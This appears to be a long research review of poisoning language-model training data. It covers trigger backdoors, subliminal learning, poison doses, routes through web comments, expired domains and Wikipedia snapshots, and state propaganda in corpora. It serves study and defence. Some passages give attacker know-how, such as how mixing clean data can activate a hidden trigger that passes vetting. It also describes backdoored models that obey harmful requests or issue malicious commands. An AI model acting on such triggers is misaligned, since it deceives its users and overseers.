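Adding clean data weakened the poison behind the slanted answers about Biden and in Phantom Transfer, but Clarke and colleagues found a case where it made the poison take effect. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained a copy on those lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered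 in German 72% of the time when the user gave that first name, and never for the other users tested.

Extra training doesn't explain this, because a model trained for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still never used German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model could associate German with either. Associating it with the task takes a smaller change to the weights, and the German then stays hidden, because ordinary questions aren't number lists. The clean lists show the same task without the German-speaking teacher's influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model:

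L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

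L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03

and adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76

Unrelated clean data would leave L at 0.03. The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the fact that 0.76 is close to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned lists sometimes worked without any clean ones.

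Adding clean examples also strengthened the trigger's effect in experiments that didn't involve subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model and a small Gemma 3 model on 600 examples of outdated bird names, all for users with the trigger name. At most 10% of the models' answers to such users showed a 19th-century persona. After the researchers added 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users, the rates were 72% and 77%. The model judge was lenient in recognising the persona, but equally so before and after the clean examples were added. In a third experiment, where the models were trained on answers that gamed a scoring rule, clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

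The trigger probably explains the difference from Phantom Transfer. If the poisoning has no trigger, a clean example contradicts the poisoned ones, because it shows the model behaving normally where the poisoner wants a slant. When there is a trigger, a clean example without it helps the model learn when the planted behaviour applies. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from both kinds of data in nine versions of the German experiment, and the effect disappeared in all nine.

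The clean data also has to resemble the poison. General instruction data had no such effect on the bird names or the number lists, and only a slight one on the answers that gamed a scoring rule. In principle, a dialect could serve as the trigger instead of a name, with harmless answers to similar requests in standard English as the contrast. The LessWrong experiment on bad medical advice used data of this form, so its harmless half may have strengthened the trigger.

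A developer who tests a contractor's batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then produce the planted behaviour by mixing the batch with similar data from elsewhere. The evidence so far comes from small models and constructed datasets, and none of it comes from pretraining.

### From a favourite president to an ideology

A model that names Reagan as its favourite leader hasn't necessarily become more conservative. Draganov and colleagues' scores count names, so they don't show whether the model has a political outlook or just a fondness for one man. Their broader score is only slightly wider, since for Catholicism it also accepts Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy. A much better test would be to ask the pro-Reagan students and their matched controls survey questions about taxes or immigration. Graham and colleagues did something similar with answers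 on economics, but their training data stated economic views openly.

The persona experiments are a stronger reason to expect that unstated ideology can transfer. Training on the bird names changed what models said about technology and the current era, though the training data mentioned neither. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that models already associate political views with one another, so someone might evoke a whole outlook through nonpolitical details. But a dictator or a distant century is unusually distinctive. An ordinary conservative or socialist shares most tastes and habits with everyone else, so harmless details would probably indicate their politics much less clearly.

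Hostility towards a group is even further from what these experiments tested, because Draganov and colleagues always told the teacher to favour its target. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, which suggests that safety training can interfere when the desired persona is repugnant, although Gemma 3 produced such data without difficulty.

The most direct evidence on politics comes from an experiment that a LessWrong user called Keshavs published in August 2026. According to Clarke and colleagues, Keshavs used subliminal learning to plant a political bias in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The training set had 20,000 examples, of which between 100 and 4,000 were poisoned. The effect didn't grow in proportion to the poison rate. The bias was triggered by text at the start of the model's own answer, which people who type questions into a chatbot don't normally control.

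## How much poison it takes

Researchers have reported effects from poison rates below 0.001% and above 50%. The lowest rates come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Their evidence is good for the behaviour they tested, but they didn't test whether poisoning could plant a false belief.

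### Doses side by side

| Experiment and stage | Target | Poison rate | Poison count | Effect (control in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | 250 documents | Gibberish in every model (normal text without the trigger) |
| Alber and colleagues, pretraining | False vaccine claims | 0.001% of tokens | About 2,000 articles | 4.8 points more harmful passages than the control |
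| Graf and colleagues, pretraining | Preference for a brand | 0.001% of tokens | About 10,000 comments, with many repeats | Planted brand preferred in 63.7% of comparisons (52.5%) |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, pretraining | 100 false or slanted comparisons | 0.1% of tokens | 4,000 exchanges, each repeated about 250 times | Planted answer preferred up to 25 points more often than in the control |
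| Chaudhari and colleagues, instruction tuning | Covert advertising | 0.25% of examples | 25 examples | Advertisement in 69.4% of answers (0%) |
| Yan and colleagues, instruction tuning | Negative view of Joe Biden | 1% of examples | 520 examples | 44.5% of answers negative (0.5%) |
| Abbas and colleagues, instruction tuning | Hostility towards users of AAVE | 1.31% of examples | 200 examples | Toxicity of 66.1 in one model (0.6) and 2.4 in another (5.3) |
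| Tian and Rizoiu, continued pretraining | False claim about arson arrests | 1.76% of tokens | 100 passages | Claim in 15 of 36 answers (3 of 36) |
| Churina and colleagues, continued pretraining | 52 false facts | 50% of examples | Roughly 450 texts per fact | 27–33% of answers gave the falsehood |
| Slocum and colleagues, continued pretraining | One false claim at a time | 50% of documents | 40,000 documents | Most claims survived challenge |
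| Chen, He and colleagues, instruction tuning | Right-leaning outlook | 100% of examples | 1,000 answers | GPT-3.5 scored +0.83 on guns (−0.11 before training) |

Much of the range comes from differences in the size of the training set, so a 50% dose can contain less poison than a 0.001% dose. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, which made up 50% of a small training set. At 500 tokens each, those documents would total 20 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. The 0.001% rate from the vaccine experiment would mean about 119,000 articles in that corpus.

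The amount of poison needed also depends on the stage of training. Instruction data often contains only a few examples on any one subject, so a small number of poisoned examples can outnumber them. Developers may also train on the same examples several times, so a count of poisoned texts should specify whether it includes repeats. The experiment with false comparisons used about 4,000 distinct texts, or about one million counting repeats.

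Some targets are harder than others, and the same dose can look strong or weak depending on how its effect is measured. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, for example, the same false statements about capitals had a far larger effect on direct comparisons than on the guessing game.

Even within one experiment, a higher rate needn't mean a stronger effect. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used had no effect when they were the whole training set but worked when they made up about 5% of it. The rate is more informative about damage to a model as a whole. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* examines how a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share of its data rises, but a poisoner who wants to plant one claim would prefer to leave that quality intact.

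### 250 documents for models of every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models read far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

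Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers then tested whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, measured by the rise in perplexity. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

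The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the largest model had needed the same percentage as the smaller one, poisoning it would have taken about 5,400 documents. The models also learned the behaviour at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

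The researchers tested another behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. It needed somewhat more of them when many were in the same batch, perhaps because they then produced fewer separate updates. Earlier training on clean text gave little protection, since copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through and near the end all learned the switch after about four fully poisoned batches.

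Finetuning produced the same pattern. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. An automated search for a formula that fitted the results produced

S = 0.86 × n^(−r), where r = 0.86ᵏ

S is the share of triggered requests on which the attack succeeds, n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000, so a set 100 times as large requires only about three more. The researchers caution that many other formulas could fit the same results.

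The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when the amount of clean data changes, but other settings affect it a great deal. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German, cutting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Why false beliefs may need more

The trigger in these experiments appeared only in poisoned documents, so the poison effectively made up 100% of the relevant data at every corpus size. Adding clean text gave the model no examples of what should normally follow the trigger, so it did not train the model to stop producing gibberish there.

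A false claim about a familiar subject has competition. If k documents state the falsehood and t state the truth, then

False share = k / (k + t)

Suppose a corpus of 12 billion tokens contains 100 accurate documents about a drug. If a poisoner adds 250 false ones, the false share is 250/350, or 71%. A similar corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain about 2,170 accurate documents, so the same 250 false ones would make up only 10%. To keep the false share at 71%, the poisoner would need about 5,400. The number of documents needed to plant a claim of this kind might therefore grow with the corpus, although Souly and colleagues found no such growth for attacks that made models produce gibberish.

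This assumes that models roughly follow the balance of the evidence. They might instead favour the truth, for example because true statements fit together better. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the error-generating program could have produced. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

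In a model with 86 million parameters, correct solutions scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when the errors all followed one false rule. The small shortfall below 50% came mostly from differences in length. Models this small showed some preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none over errors that followed this rule. Poisoning that repeats one claim is closer to the consistent case. However, correct solutions scored 55.6% against a different consistent rule, and errors in algebra may not behave like false claims about vaccines.

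Some direct evidence suggests that competing text matters. When Yan and colleagues added unslanted answers about Biden without changing the number of slanted ones, the slant weakened considerably. Tens of thousands of examples on other subjects had not had this effect. The results from Churina and colleagues point the same way, since far more answers flipped when half of the texts were false than when a tenth were, but the number of false texts in that experiment rose along with their share.

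A false belief may also be harder to learn than gibberish, because the model has to express it in answers to many different questions. Souly and colleagues distinguish planted beliefs from attacks that only turn the output into gibberish, and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that some do. The researchers tried, in 161 finetuning runs, to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model use a software tool without the user's knowledge. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 reached the required 90% success rate, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. The number needed may therefore vary greatly between behaviours, even if it is nearly constant for any one of them.

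Nobody has established the minimum number of documents needed to make a model believe a false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents per fact for its comparison models, and Slocum and colleagues used 40,000. Both groups wanted the belief to take hold, so these figures aren't minimums.

Dilution by accurate text does not protect obscure subjects. If the corpus contains no accurate text about a small company or a recent event, the subject's name works much like a rare trigger, and a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough regardless of the corpus's size. Larger models may also learn a claim from fewer mentions, which could offset some of the dilution.

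### The closest test so far

The obvious experiment would keep the number of false documents fixed while enlarging a corpus that also contains the truth. Nobody appears to have published one by late 2026, but the results from Graf and colleagues allow a rough version for brand preferences. They set the poison by rate and gave larger models more text, so some combinations of model and rate contained similar amounts of poison:

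- A 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% read about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the planted brand rose by 9.5 points.
- A 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% read about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points.

The larger model was trained on about 11 times as much text in total, yet the poison affected it slightly more. Across all 15 combinations of size and rate, the shift before instruction tuning followed the total amount of poison fairly closely, until the shift leveled off at about 20 points. So the amount of poison seems to matter more than the rate for a simple preference too.

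That only somewhat weakens the argument from competition. Whether Boeing is better than Airbus has no settled answer, so ordinary web text doesn't consistently contradict the poison as it would a claim that Marseille is the capital of France. The larger models were also trained on more text, and if they learned faster from each poisoned comment, this could have hidden the effect of dilution.

### Larger models in finetuning

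*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on model size. They finetuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and they trained each model for five passes through its training set. The three kinds of poison were harmful answers, insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year, and slanted answers about Joe Biden.

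For the political condition, the researchers had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 questions for testing. The clean data consisted of excerpts from books. They scored each model's bias before and after training on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the difference as the measure of what it had learned. They then fitted an equation of the form

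Learned score = α + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters, with adjustments for the poison rate and the model series. A positive β means that larger models learned more from the same poison.

| Kind of poison | β after one pass (P value) | β after five passes (P value) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Slanted answers about Biden | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.040 (0.022) |
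| Insecure code in a certain year | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.024 (0.129) |

A tenfold increase in size raised the learned political bias by about 0.09 (0.040 × 2.3) on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the logarithm is natural, as the spacing of the graphs suggests. The effect is modest, and after a single pass it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the slant. Bowen and colleagues note that its 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable for its size, which may explain the pattern. When they excluded Gemma 2, the upward trend for the political slant became statistically significant after every pass. But removing the only series that clearly runs against the trend is bound to strengthen it, so the result for all eight series is more reliable.

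The researchers also finetuned OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score after five passes, and GPT-3.5 became significantly biased. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the finetuned GPT-4o mini. Models much larger than most in this research can therefore pick up a slant from at most 100 examples. It is hard to judge the effect of size itself from these results, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes.

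The political condition also lacks a matched control with neutral answers about Biden, and the book excerpts contain little to counteract the slanted answers. The researchers used the same learning rate for every open model. Learning rate strongly affects how much poison a model needs, so using different learning rates for large and small models might change the trend. In the extended 2024 version, Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the trend weakened at lower poison rates, but they tested none below 0.5%.

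Earlier results on the effect of model size were mixed. Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues report that the 11-billion-parameter model was the least susceptible in Wan and colleagues' other experiment, which aimed to make models fail at their tasks.

### What later training removes

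These finetuning experiments tested the models without further clean training, so they measured how readily a model learns from poison. The effect of poisoned pretraining data also depends on how much of it survives post-training. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of the shift. At a 0.1% poison rate, the smallest and largest models had both shifted by about 19 points before instruction tuning. Afterward, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

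*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The poison was meant to make the models produce a malicious command in response to a trigger. Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the researchers counted a success if any attempt contained the command. For the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate after all post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

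Two differences between the designs could explain the conflict. First, clean post-training data never contradicts a malicious command that follows a trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in that data. A preference between two brands has no separate trigger, so general changes in how the model answers questions may affect it more. Second, the measures differ. Thirty-two attempts can reveal a behaviour that a model shows only occasionally, while a comparison of likelihoods shows only which answer is more likely.

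The variety of the poison may matter most. Graf and colleagues used 40 short exchanges for each pair of brands. At the 0.1% rate, and assuming 50 tokens per exchange, their largest model would have trained on each exchange about 26,000 times. The agent experiment used documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. A larger model may memorise a repeated exchange more exactly without connecting it to other questions. Instruction tuning could then easily change its answers. Neither group tested this explanation, but it fits what Slocum and colleagues found, that varied documents produce beliefs that generalise better.

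In the agent experiment, documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. If the same is true of misinformation, articles might work better than the sample chats used in the experiment with false comparisons.

The size ranges barely overlap, since the brand experiment stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and the agent experiment began at 0.6 billion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear pattern for false comparisons. The finding that larger models keep less of the poison's effect comes from the experiment whose target is closest to misinformation, but it rests on three pairs of brands and remaining shifts of only a few points. It is therefore weak evidence that post-training would remove the effect from a much larger model.

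## Evidence from the open web and from deployed chatbots

In almost all of these experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider has to publish it somewhere and hope that a crawler collects the page and that a developer's filters keep it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to improve an outsider's chances. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and a few of those addresses belong to expired domains, so whoever buys such a domain decides what developers download from it. The second way uses Wikipedia. Its editors undo most vandalism, but developers train on snapshots of the site, so a false edit that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in the data even if an editor removes it minutes later.

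Carlini and colleagues concluded that an attacker could poison a substantial part of a dataset at a reasonable cost, and they proposed low-overhead defences. But Wikipedia is only a tiny part of a modern corpus such as Olmo 3's, so an attacker who wants to plant text on a large scale needs a way to get it onto ordinary web pages.

### From a comment section to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which let people add text to pages they don't own. They estimated the chance that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen web page would put the text into a training corpus:

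P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with their own and ran the program that extracts a page's main text, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the Olmo 3 filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed every filter.

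These filters score whole pages and don't check facts. A test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed them. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made little difference. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds to suit the filters didn't help much either.

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made models write gibberish. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get that many into a corpus. Planting a false belief may take far more. The smallest dose of vaccine misinformation tested was one million tokens, or about 20,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. To get that many into a corpus, an attacker would have to try about 15 million pages, of which roughly 500,000 would have comments.

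The estimate is probably too high for an ordinary web user. Graf and colleagues counted every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a larger count they found that only 23% of such pages had a form that worked without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. They posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. They also tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or laxer.

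Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In one test of this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2% and a trigger phrase in 6.7%. Rewriting may protect a model against gibberish and trigger phrases much better than against misinformation, which reads like any other text.

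Text from advertisements doesn't get into Common Crawl's archive, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a browser fills them by running a script and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. When the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most slots held an advertisement, but usually in a separate frame whose text isn't part of the surrounding page. The few slots with text in the page itself contained nothing an advertiser had written.

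### What planted comments did to models

Reaching the corpus is only half the task. For their brand-preference experiments, the same researchers wrote the poison as short questions and answers, some labelled as chats and some without labels, like ordinary comments. The table gives the increase in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens:

| Parameters | Chat labels: before → after instruction tuning | No labels: before → after instruction tuning |
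|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 17.7 → 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 19.4 → 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 | 19.6 → 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 | 17.4 → 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 | 18.2 → −0.3 |

The base models learned the preference about equally well from both formats. After instruction tuning, the two largest models kept no measurable preference from the unlabelled text, the format closest to what someone would post under an article. With chat labels, they kept 0.9 to 3.3 points across the three poison rates.

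So the risk from comments is better established for base models than for chatbots. The poison rate was also high for this kind of attack, because comments are short and would probably make up far less than 0.1% of a corpus's tokens.

### Looked up or learned

When a deployed chatbot repeats a planted falsehood, the cause may be retrieval, which the press often confuses with training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Training takes far longer than that, so despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page through a search.

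The simplest way to tell whether a chatbot got a false claim from retrieval or from training is to check the claim's date. If the claim is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have learned it in training. For older claims, a tester can turn off web search and ask again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but may also have made it up or gone along with a leading question. Citations are weaker evidence, because a chatbot can cite a page in support of something it would have written anyway.

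Timing also makes it almost certain that the best-known success of people who post falsehoods to spoil AI training data came from retrieval rather than training. Their main meeting place is r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after a bite from his vice president. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that by June 25 the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting the story as fact in an AI summary. AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the posts, but the summary appeared only 18 days after the invented death, and DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, including one that Anthropic released in 2025, before the posts were written.

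A smaller project, Poison Fountain, offers crawlers code with hidden errors. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that five people run it and that the research on small numbers of poisoned documents inspired them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider aim as making future models too unreliable to use. There seems to be no published evidence that either group has changed what any model learned. Filters might well let the posts through, but a claim about the president's death has to compete with an enormous amount of accurate text. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group satire.

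### The Pravda network and the chatbot audits

State propaganda raises the same problem with far more text. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the articles might be intended to influence chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

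The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) attributed this to flooded training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also stated that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, and cited NewsGuard's audit as evidence. The audit recorded only the chatbots' answers, so it can't show where those answers came from.

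Other audits have found quite different rates. The August figures below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the January figure comes from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports the April test. The most recent test is from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which NewsGuard also worked on.

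| Date | Chatbots and subject | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Ten, on false claims in the news | 18% |
| March 2025 | Ten, on 15 Pravda stories | 33% |
| April 2025 | Four, on claims from the Pravda network | 5% |
| August 2025 | Ten, on false claims in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | Eleven, on ten false claims in the news | Over 28% |
| July 2026 | Six, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | About 25%, including muddled answers |

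About half of the near-doubling in wrong answers between August 2024 and August 2025 came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined, rather than from growing contamination. The Decoder reports that they declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, after they had gained live web search. They answered 18% of all questions wrongly in 2024, or 26% of those they answered, and 35% in 2025. Web search probably accounts for part of the rest of the rise, since it gave the chatbots access to unreliable pages about recent events.

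In the newest audit, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each false story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They challenged falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

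All 15 stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so most of them were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training. The models more likely failed because they drew on retrieved pages or accepted the question's premise. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, which supports the retrieval explanation.

### Gaps in the search results

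Alyukov and colleagues tested whether grooming explains why chatbots cite Pravda sites. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories.

Only 21 answers supported a falsehood, and 34 cited a Pravda site, mostly while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Nearly all the citations came in answers to the narrow questions. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, so a chatbot uses whatever pages exist. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

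This explanation is convincing for the citations but not for the false answers. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a falsehood, which leaves 17 of the 21 false answers unexplained. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while Copilot gave almost all of the answers with Pravda links. The other 17 false answers might have come from other web pages or from training, or the chatbots might have made them up. A claim learned in training needn't come with a citation, and the researchers didn't repeat the questions with web search turned off.

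Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. A propagandist can fill a void deliberately, and planted text has the least competition in a training corpus when its subject is obscure. An article on Riddle, a website about Russian politics, makes the related point that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

The gap between 5% and 33% may come mostly from differences in method. Alyukov and colleagues included questions on widely debunked claims, tested fewer chatbots, and counted an answer only if it confirmed the falsehood. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Since NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, outsiders can't check how much this mattered.

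### Propaganda in the training corpora

The evidence that propaganda reaches training data is stronger than the evidence that the Pravda network has changed any model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 articles from the network's English site in Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 pages a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up 0.002% of it. They could still have been most of the crawl's pages on some minor Kremlin story.

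To find out what a model had trained on, the auditors gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of known articles. It completed a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model had almost certainly trained on it. But a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject, and the auditors didn't test whether this one would.

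The auditors couldn't run the test on most Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023. Other campaigns left little or no trace in the model. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text the auditors tried. The crawler had missed most articles from a network of sites linked to Chinese public-relations firms, because the pages load their articles with scripts. It misses advertisements for the same reason. But the same sites also carry press releases that load without scripts, and some of these reached the model. It completed one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, announcing a documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word, and it reproduced phone numbers and addresses from others.

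DFRLab also states that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model, which seems too strong. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of the planted brand preference. Tian and Rizoiu used further training to replace false capitals with the original, true ones, although this damaged some of their models in other ways.

State media as a whole occupy much more of the web than the Pravda network does. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets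 went from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. The sharp change after late 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers. The "controlled" label is broad and covers Al Jazeera and, under the 2025 classification, Voice of America.

The shares are far higher in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of those pages in both languages. So a model that answers in Uyghur may have learned about politics from very few independent sources.

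### An experiment with Chinese state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such text changes models' answers. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection, for long passages that matched articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or distributed through an official app. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of the copies.

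The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They followed this with ordinary post-training in English. They asked each model 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also moved the model in that direction, but less. Because the other state-controlled news covered the same events, the result suggests that the scripted wording itself had an effect.

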